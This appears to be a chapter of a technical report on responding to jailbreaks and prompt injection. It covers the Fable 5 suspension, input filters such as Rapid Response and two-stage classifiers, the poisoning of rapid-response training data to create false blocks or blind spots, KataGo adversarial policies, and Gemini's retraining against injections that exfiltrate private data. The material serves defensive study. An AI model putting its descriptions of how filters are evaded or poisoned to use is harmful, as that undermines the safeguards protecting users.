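The US government learned of the Amazon report and issued an export control directive on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

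According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government cited national security authorities, but its letter gave no details of the concern. Officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic understood to be the reason for the directive. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to other companies would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

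Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access to routine defensive work and not exposed any ability unique to Mythos 5.

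Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of that increase, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies it. The 99% figure also does not measure how well the classifier stops other techniques.

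The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days offline. It had been available for three days before the suspension.

### Whether the jailbreak justified a suspension

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak would have scored CJS-0. Weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so the capability gain was 0. The short prompt would have scored high on ease of use, but under the draft rules an assessor would not have reached that criterion.

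The rating therefore depends entirely on one comparison, which Anthropic ran itself. Under the draft scale, a developer cannot use its judgement to lower a final score, but it can still score capability gain too leniently. Anthropic also designed the scale after the event, when it had an obvious interest in showing that the government had overreacted.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the same technique could have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. It shows only that other models could find the particular flaws in the Amazon report. To test for the greater ability, an assessor would apply the technique to much harder software and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it has published only the easier comparison.

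The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the incident as routine defensive work. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. But Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the Amazon researchers obtained at least one thing that the safeguards were supposed to withhold. The code still added nothing to an attacker's abilities if Haiku 4.5 could also produce it.

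The government's best argument would have been uncertainty. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had got past safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and they may not have known how far the bypass went. In the earlier calculation, a very large *H* can justify a short suspension even when *p* is low. But Anthropic said the same day that GPT-5.5 could match the results. Officials had good reason to check that claim, but they needed stronger evidence that the jailbreak made something worse possible for each further day they kept the model offline.

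Uncertainty also doesn't explain why the government chose to exclude foreigners. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as easily, and if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would not have stopped that person. The draft scale would not have supported a suspension either, even at a higher score. Anthropic promises only to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and it does not link any level to switching off a model.

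Independent opinion on the case is divided and based on limited information. Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the US response outsized, but admits it knows very little about the specifics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the case to argue that a limited jailbreak can still be dangerous in a high-risk field, though they call this one "alleged". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led another part of the government to act. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both sets extraordinarily strong.

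### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

A jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol makes the decision on Fable 5 harder to explain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Its breadth score should be well above that of the narrow jailbreak Anthropic described. Yet FAR.AI described GPT-5.6 Sol as being on the market on 29 July.

FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results are compatible. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and presented its tests as a minimum standard, so a more skilled or patient attacker could succeed where it failed. Its result suggests that the jailbreak was difficult to discover, which would lower the overall score. The score for capability gain would depend on whether the jailbroken model let attackers do anything they could not already do with other tools.

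An emergency order may also have been less necessary. Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models after the Fable 5 suspension and chose to release them in stages. A developer that starts with a small group of users can fix a jailbreak before most people have access, and it has fewer customers to cut off if it has to suspend the model. A staged release therefore affects how much harm a jailbreak can do and how much a response disrupts customers. The CJS score includes neither factor, so two jailbreaks with the same score could justify different responses. Without a published account of the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether such differences influenced its decision on Fable 5.

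## Blocking a known attack with an input filter

An input filter is often the quickest lasting repair that leaves the service running. It is separate from the main model, so the operator can replace it without changing the main model's weights. It can also be small. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter with 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that such filters protect. But a filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case where some traffic bypassed the filters for 11 months.

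### What a filter can match

The simplest filter is an exact signature. The operator stores the text of an observed attack, or a short fingerprint computed from it, and blocks any identical request. This takes minutes to set up and almost never affects honest users, but an attacker can get past it by changing a word.

A regular expression is a pattern that matches many texts, such as one phrase followed by any number of words and then another phrase. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a pattern for each attack example. Their software rejected any pattern that missed the attack or matched a known harmless request, and the model had up to five attempts to write one that passed. The finished filter blocks any request that matches at least one of the accepted patterns.

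Other filters compare meaning instead of wording. They use an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, as stateful detection does for images. A simple statistical classifier can then learn which embeddings tend to belong to attacks. Training the classifier takes little computation because the encoder stays the same. In this training, Peng and colleagues gave each harmless request five times the weight of an attack, which discourages false alarms.

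The most flexible option is to fine-tune a language model that already labels requests as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, so the model can learn an attack's purpose as well as its wording. This takes more computation than the other methods, though Anthropic's fine-tuning took only 30 to 40 minutes.

Some filters avoid retraining by keeping a library of past attacks and looking up the closest matches to each new request. One filter that Peng and colleagues tested inserts the five most similar attacks into a classifier's prompt as examples. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a system that updates its library as it handles new attacks and detects six kinds of jailbreak with an average accuracy of 85%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak collections and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly. If an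 operator relied on a monthly search alone, a jailbreak could stay usable for a month after publication. Ming and colleagues object that a library can't contain attacks that nobody has encountered yet, and that such filters generalise weakly to variants.

### The Rapid Response procedure

A defender who has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it. A classifier trained on that example could easily learn the wrong lesson, such as blocking every request on the same subject. Peng and colleagues deal with this through jailbreak proliferation, which means using a language model to generate many variants of an observed jailbreak as training data for a filter. Their procedure, Rapid Response, has five steps:

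1. The developer observes a successful jailbreak, usually by reviewing replies after the model has sent them.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak and writes new versions aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 versions of each strategy.
3. The developer adds an equal number of harmless requests. These came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
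4. The developer fine-tunes the filter on the combined set, which contained roughly 10,000 to 12,000 texts.
5. The developer sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses the same share of harmless requests as before.

To test this, Peng and colleagues ran six published jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each protected by a filter called Llama Guard 2. They used three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the defender's examples. They used the second to test the same strategies on new requests, and the third to test variants the defender had not seen, such as the same strategy with an extra layer of disguise.

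After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies, a more than 240-fold reduction. On the unseen variants the reduction was 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about 4 would still succeed with the same strategy and about 64 with a variant. An attacker who adapts the jailbreak slightly therefore does about 16 times better than one who reuses it. (Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its Fable 5 classifier is also for a technique already seen.)

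Regular expressions also did well on the same strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction after one example. But both they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the variants. A regular expression is therefore a reasonable stopgap during the hours it takes a developer to train and check something better.

The generated variants account for much of the fine-tuned filter's success. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when Peng and colleagues trained the filter without variants, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants per strategy. When training without variants, they repeated the original example until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples, not their number. The same variants cut the success rate only by about half against regular expressions and embeddings. Using the strongest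 model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, although results for the models in between did not improve steadily with model strength.

Some of the variants were useless. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the generator was supposed to write a jailbreak asking for bomb instructions but instead wrote a request for help building a community warning device. Labelling such a text as an attack trains the filter to block harmless requests. A few such errors among thousands of examples may not matter much, but defenders can't assume that the generator's output matches its label.

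The experiment also assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak and can tell that it worked. Its six strategies were all public and automated, and may be easier to recognise than attacks written by a skilled person. One of them failed against Llama Guard 2 every time until Peng and colleagues exploited the filter's tendency to follow instructions, a weakness that a regular expression doesn't have.

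### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the operator can score a sample of harmless requests and set the threshold so that only the top 0.1% exceed it. That is 20 requests in a sample of 20,000 but only three in a sample of 3,000, where a few odd requests could shift the threshold considerably.

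A filter's results also depend on the choice of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues set their threshold on the same data they used for training. A classifier usually does better on its training texts than on new ones, so the real false positive rate may be higher than the target. Refusals of WildChat queries did rise slightly in their results. They also point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat. Some of the fine-tuned filter's apparent skill at telling attacks from harmless requests may therefore come from learning what WildChat conversations look like.

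A filter that rarely blocks harmless requests overall can still block them often in one field. Most chatbot users never ask about advanced biology, so a filter could block many biologists without raising its overall error rate much. An operator needs to test the filter separately on harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

### Testing on later attacks

Anthropic ran both kinds of check when it tested Rapid Response on human-written attacks. It took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had used in an earlier exercise to try to break its classifiers, and split them in half by date. It then generated variants of the attacks in the first half and trained a classifier on them. On the second half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

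Splitting the data by date is a harder test than splitting it at random, because people who write jailbreaks tend to revise a promising attempt many times. Suppose each attack has ten slightly different versions, and a developer assigns each version to training or testing by coin toss. For any version in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other nine is in the training set is 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8%. The test would then mostly measure whether the filter recognises near-copies. A split by date tests the filter on attacks written after its training data ends, as it would encounter in service.

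Even so, a split by date is easier than real use in one respect. The testers who wrote the later prompts were trying to beat the old classifier and had no chance to probe the new one. Some would also have continued in the second half with ideas they had begun in the first. The 0.53% figure therefore applies to attackers who have not yet reacted to the fix, not to adaptive ones.

The new classifier also blocked more legitimate science. On biology questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer to the forbidden subject than ordinary traffic is, so the rate doesn't apply to users in general, but biology students might well notice the false positives. Anthropic expects that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce the problem.

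### How quickly a filter goes out of date

A filter that works today can lose accuracy as people invent new jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

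Defenders could have people label each week's traffic and retrain the detector on it, but this would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues instead tried letting the detector label the traffic itself. Each week, they classified the new requests with the current version, added its answers to the training set as if they were correct, and trained the next version on everything collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the average share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same result as retraining with correct labels.

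This result is surprising because a detector that labels its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. The method worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's attacks were similar enough to earlier ones that the detector labeled nearly all of them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the slightly different attacks of the following week.

The method was much weaker when the detector started with only a week of correctly labelled data. Piet and colleagues could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining. A detector that they never retrained caught 95.5%, so monthly retraining barely helped. Retraining on only the most uncertain requests to save computation backfired, probably because the detector is most likely to mislabel those.

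The retrained detector misses most attacks of an entirely new kind. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated techniques that were absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. To find such attacks, they built a separate monitor that does not rely on how a request is worded. It takes requests that produced a harmful reply and replaces the harmful question with ten others on different subjects. If the rest of the prompt gets harmful answers to at least five kinds of question, the monitor flags it as a universal jailbreak. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the two new kinds of attack. Its false positive rate was 1%, ten times the detector's, so it is better suited to alerting analysts than to blocking users or retraining a filter automatically.

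Jailbreaks may change faster than the dataset suggests. About 3,000 of its jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 templates from one website, combined with different harmful questions, which could make one week look more like the next than it would in real traffic. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. The data end in 2023, before developers widely used classifiers that gave jailbreak writers a reason to change their methods.

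An operator could also retrain the filter when attacks change instead of on a fixed schedule. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors the main model's internal activity and raises an alert when the attacks as a group no longer resemble earlier ones. The operator can then investigate a possible new source of attacks or recalibrate the filter. The detector doesn't judge individual requests, so an ordinary filter still screens each one.

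### Reading the request and the reply together

Some attacks look harmless to an input filter, even one trained recently. The harmful request may be scattered through a long document, or the reply may use code words that only make sense alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such attacks could get past Anthropic's earlier system, which used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Many of these attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a set of hard science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

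Anthropic's researchers replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request together with the reply as the model writes it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The old rate would have produced about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Testers found five in 569,000 attempts on a later version, where the old rate would have produced nearly 11. Together the two results are better evidence of an improvement, though the tests differed in their questions and rewards.

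Reading everything with a large classifier is expensive, so the later version has two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block. The two need different thresholds:

- The researchers set the first so that the small classifier flags the vast majority of known attacks. A false alarm at this stage costs only some computation, so it can flag about 10% of traffic.
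- They set the second by its effect on users. On its own, the larger classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The small classifier takes about a third as much compute to run as the large one. Checking everything with the small classifier and a tenth of it with the large one takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as using the large classifier throughout. But an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one.

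The final version needs even less computation because its first stage uses the main model's own internal activity. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for a system Anthropic had described a year earlier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the test questions. But the paper reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. All these figures come from the developer, and the failure to find a jailbreak in 1,700 hours is weaker evidence if the most capable attackers were not among the testers.

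Operators can also use the main model to find attacks that their filters miss. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. The 78% figure measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed. A 1% rate also means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for blocking. But the model has already processed the conversation, so the check takes little extra compute. Anthropic says that since June these checks have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped to improve its other classifiers.

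### Updating a filter in production

Laboratory results leave out much of the work of updating a commercial filter. Staff at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, used to find attacks, label new examples and retrain the filter by hand, and could handle three or four new threats a month. Ming and colleagues built a system that automates most of this. They report that it adapts the filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months from April 2026, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over, about twice the old pace, though these figures are the company's own. The system needs at least 30 examples of each threat to start, whereas Peng and colleagues got their main results from a single example of each strategy.

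Sangfor's system handles new subjects as well as new jailbreaks. For example, a filter may miss requests for help with illegal gambling because nobody trained it on gambling. To find such gaps, the system measures how far each conversation is from the ten most similar texts in the training data. It groups the most unusual conversations, and once a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what users want, or noise.

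The training data contains matched harmful and harmless examples. For a new jailbreak style, the system also rewrites ordinary requests in that style, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the style. For a new subject, every harmless example is about the same subject as the harmful ones. A request for help running a betting scheme might be paired with a question about how to discourage a friend from gambling. Unrelated harmless requests would be less useful, because the filter could distinguish them from the harmful ones by subject alone.

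The system also corrects for the old filter's tendency, on an unfamiliar subject, to either block or allow nearly everything. It tests the old filter on the new examples and gives more weight to the type the filter gets wrong, whether those it should block or those it should allow. When Ming and colleagues reversed this weighting in an experiment, the updated filter performed worse.

Before the filter is trained, a language model checks whether each example is labeled correctly, using criteria written for that particular threat. A second set of checks covers the whole batch. For a new jailbreak style, the examples must include all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, and 20% to 30% of the harmless ones must be difficult cases. Anything that fails goes back for rewriting. These checks would probably catch errors like the one involving the community warning device.

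### When attackers write the training data

An update process that learns from attacks uses text that attackers wrote, which makes it a target for poisoning. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what could happen if an attacker submitted corrupted jailbreaks to a Rapid Response system. The attacker could not change the harmless examples or the labels, and every submission had to be a working jailbreak so that the developer would accept it.

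About 18 corrupted submissions were enough to affect 1% of a training set of 6,000 texts. At that rate, the researchers could cause either of two failures. The first is a false block, in which the filter rejects a kind of harmless request chosen by the attacker. When they targeted professional law, the updated filter blocked 98% of harmless questions on the subject. Across five target subjects, it blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on the target subject and 4.7% on other subjects. For some question formats, it blocked every harmless question. An attacker could use this to make a chatbot useless for one profession or stop it from answering questions about a particular company.

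The second failure is a blind spot, where the filter still catches ordinary attacks but misses harmful requests that contain a feature the attacker has chosen. In the worst case, the filter missed 96% of these requests. The blind spot sometimes included jailbreaks that the developer had just trained the filter to block.

The language model that writes the variants is the weak point because it has to read each submitted jailbreak, which exposes it to prompt injection. A single successful injection can corrupt several training examples. Huang and colleagues used Gemini models to write the variants and Llama Guard 4 as the filter. They did not attack any company's live system, and a developer may have checks that their version lacked.

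They tested two defences. In the first, a separate language model screened every submission before the generator read it. It missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. An attacker who needed 18 corrupted submissions to get through would have to send about 18 ÷ 0.103 = 175, which would be easier to notice, particularly if they came from a few accounts. But the screen missed 24.1% of the type of corruption that was hardest to detect, so about 75 would be enough. The second defence, cleaning the flagged submissions, worked poorly. In 35% of cases nothing was left, and 56% still contained traces of the corruption. Since Rapid Response can work from one good example, a developer loses little by discarding doubtful submissions.

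The second defence was to generate the variants with a model specially trained to resist prompt injection. In the test on professional law, this reduced false blocks from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tried it only in that setting, against fixed attacks they had written by hand, and they expect an adaptive attack to do better. They conclude that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning. That conclusion goes further than their experiments, which show that the standard procedure is unsafe without checks but also that fairly simple checks can remove much of the danger. It is uncertain how long those checks would keep working against an attacker who knew about them.

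Checking the generated variants as well as the submissions should help. Sangfor's label check, for instance, should reject a harmless law question marked as a jailbreak. But Ming and colleagues designed it to catch a generator's ordinary mistakes, and an attacker might find examples that pass it. A person could also read the original jailbreaks and a sample of the variants. This is feasible because the procedure needs so few originals, and an hour of reading adds little delay when deployment can take days.

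Testing the finished filter is a less reliable safeguard. Suppose an attacker targets a subject that accounts for one in 10,000 harmless requests, and the new filter blocks every harmless request on that subject. If the overall false positive rate was 0.05%, it would rise to only 0.06%. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare the old and new filters separately on many subjects, formats and company names. A blind spot is even harder to find, because the filter behaves normally until a request contains a feature that only the attacker knows.

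## Retraining or replacing the attacked model

An input filter leaves the model unchanged, so an attack that gets past the filter works as well as it did before. Prompt injection is especially hard to filter because the attacker's text may be an ordinary instruction, such as "Forward this to Anna", that is an attack only because it comes from a stranger's email instead of the user. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter for Google's Gemini 2.0 that flags improbable strings of text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They argue that filters don't address the underlying problem, which is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data.

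Customers who download a model can run it without a filter, so its developer has to build any resistance into the weights. If attackers steal the weights, they can perfect an attack on their own computers before sending any requests. In these cases the developer may have to retrain or replace the model. Poisoned training data can also require retraining, after someone finds the bad examples.

### Training on the worst case

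Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce:

minimise over *θ*: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss. The attacker adds an alteration *δ* from a permitted set *S*, such as all changes to an image that are too small to notice. In practice, the developer searches for the alteration that does the most damage to the current model, adjusts the weights to resist it, and searches again with the new weights.

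Retraining on recorded attacks leaves out the search:

minimise over *θ*: the average over recorded attacks *i* of *L*(*θ*, *x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Each *δ*ᵢ is now fixed, and someone chose it to fool the model with its old weights. Suppose an attacker can alter an input in three ways, which produce losses of 5, 4 and 1. The attacker uses the first, and the developer trains on it until its loss is 0.1. If this training doesn't change the other two losses, the worst-case loss falls only from 5 to 4, even though a test on the recorded attack would show a fall from 5 to 0.1.

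Full adversarial training has a similar but milder weakness. Developers can rarely compute the true maximum, so they train against the worst alteration their search finds. For language models, it is also unclear what *S* should contain, since almost any wording could be part of an attack.

### KataGo and its attackers

The most detailed record of a developer retraining a model while researchers kept attacking it comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control the most territory. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the attacks, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in visits. With about 64 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

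Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo didn't search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers fixed this by hand-coding a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. The patched version won about 46% of games against the original, so the rule did little harm to KataGo's play.

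The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness. KataGo builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that the adversary is about to capture it. This adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched version at 4,096 visits. It won 97% against the unpatched version, and still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits a move. The adversary plays Go poorly in general and loses to amateurs.

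KataGo's developer, David Wu, started retraining the program against the ring attack in December 2022. KataGo continued to play itself, but 0.08% of the games began from hand-written positions based on the attack. This share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. A retrained version from May 2023, playing without any search, beat the old adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website.

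New adversaries did much better. Wang and colleagues trained one against the May 2023 version, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against two later versions. All the adversaries in this table used some form of the ring attack:

| KataGo version | Retraining against the attack | New adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
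|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | Not given | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

Seventeen months of retraining had not removed KataGo's weakness. The rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that retraining made KataGo weaker, however, because the researchers trained each adversary differently. An attacker who kept the adversary from May 2023 could also adapt it with relatively little computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that adapting it to beat the May 2024 version took about 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 to train that version of KataGo.

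Another adversary exploited a new weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

### Nine rounds of retraining

In Wu's retraining, only a tiny share of KataGo's games involved the attack, and those games began from positions chosen in advance. Tseng and colleagues tried something closer to full adversarial training, with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the researchers trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo.

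KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained an adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions. Using 5% as much computation as the defence, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The retraining therefore made a new attack harder, at least when KataGo searched deeply.

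Retraining KataGo to resist attacks weakened its ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the retrained one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

Changing the type of neural network didn't solve the problem either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself may never learn to handle a ring.

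These results are dated, since the latest KataGo version they cover is from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues mention one other design from 2024, a hybrid of the two network types, that resisted ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

Go should be an easy case for the defender in several ways. The attacker has few legal moves, the program is far better than any human, and an amateur can learn to counter the ring attack. However, the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo. Someone attacking a hosted service would have to send their queries to the operator, who could notice them and close the account. The results therefore apply more directly to models that attackers can download.

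### Whether repeated repairs can cover everything

It is natural to ask whether nine rounds were simply too few. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when a cycle of finding and repairing attacks would eventually cover them all. They assume that:

- the number of possible attacks, *N*, is finite and fixed
- each unrepaired attack has at least a probability *ε* of discovery in every round
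- every repair works by the next round
- later changes never undo an earlier repair

A given attack then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. Adding up these probabilities for all *N* attacks gives:

probability that any attack remains ≤ *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*

This falls towards zero, so the defender eventually finishes. It takes at most ln(*N* ÷ *q*) ÷ *ε* rounds to bring the probability below *q*. With a million possible attacks, a 1% chance of finding each one per round and a target of 5%, the formula gives 1,682 rounds, or about 32 years at one round a week. A thousand times as many attacks would increase this only to 2,372 rounds. With the original million, raising the chance of discovery to 10% would cut the total to 169. In practice, a fixed testing budget gives each attack a smaller chance of discovery when there are more of them.

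Over nine rounds of retraining, KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained on and kept that ability. But each repair covered few variants of the ring attack, so many attacks remained to be found. The process would be shorter if repairs also worked against similar attacks.

Language models are less likely to meet these conditions. Further training can weaken existing safeguards, and the number of possible attacks grows whenever a model becomes able to read longer documents or use new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that, even if the number keeps growing, the defender can eventually repair each attack. However, there may always be at least one unrepaired attack, which is enough for an attacker.

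### Retraining Gemini against prompt injection

Google retrained Gemini to resist prompt injections that try to make it send out a user's private information, such as a passport number. Shi and colleagues built the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and document search while holding private information.
2. They used automated attack programs to find hidden instructions that the model obeyed, and put thousands of them into the conversations.
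3. They produced a correct reply to each attack by running the model with an added warning about private data. A second model checked the replies, and the researchers kept only those that ignored the attacker and completed the user's task.

In developing Gemini 2.5, Google fine-tuned the model on correct replies that the model itself had generated, which reduced the risk that learning them would damage its other abilities. Google also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good behaviour.

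To test the result, the researchers ran three attack programs from scratch against Gemini 2.5 and compared the success rates with those for Gemini 2.0. The training data included attacks on the email tool but not on the calendar tool.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
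| Beam search (random-looking text) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues describe the average improvement as a 47% reduction, but the six pairs of figures show a drop of 47 percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. Nearly all the protection against random-looking text carried over to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP almost disappeared there. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 also did not consistently need more queries. TAP's best calendar attack took 4,320 queries against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5.

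The model appeared much more resistant to old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They say they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only these attacks. KataGo's results differed in the same way between old and new adversaries.

Retraining worked better when combined with a simple warning, placed after the untrusted material, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. But an assistant that always obeys such a warning can't send a passport number to a travel agent when the user asks it to, so the warning may be impractical in a real product.

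Google reports no noticeable loss of ordinary performance. Its evidence includes a score of 1392 for a version of Gemini 2.5 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, about the same as other top models at the time. That score would not reveal a small loss. Detecting one would require a comparison with the same model trained without the attack data. The security improvement is also hard to attribute to retraining alone, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow the attacker's.

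The training and the tests used the same attack programs, so the tests did not measure protection against other kinds of attack. They also covered mostly text, and attacks that needed only one extra action by the model, so longer attacks might behave differently.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Longer attacks are the main concern for agents that operate a web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company retrains its Atlas browser agent, which can click and type on websites for the user.

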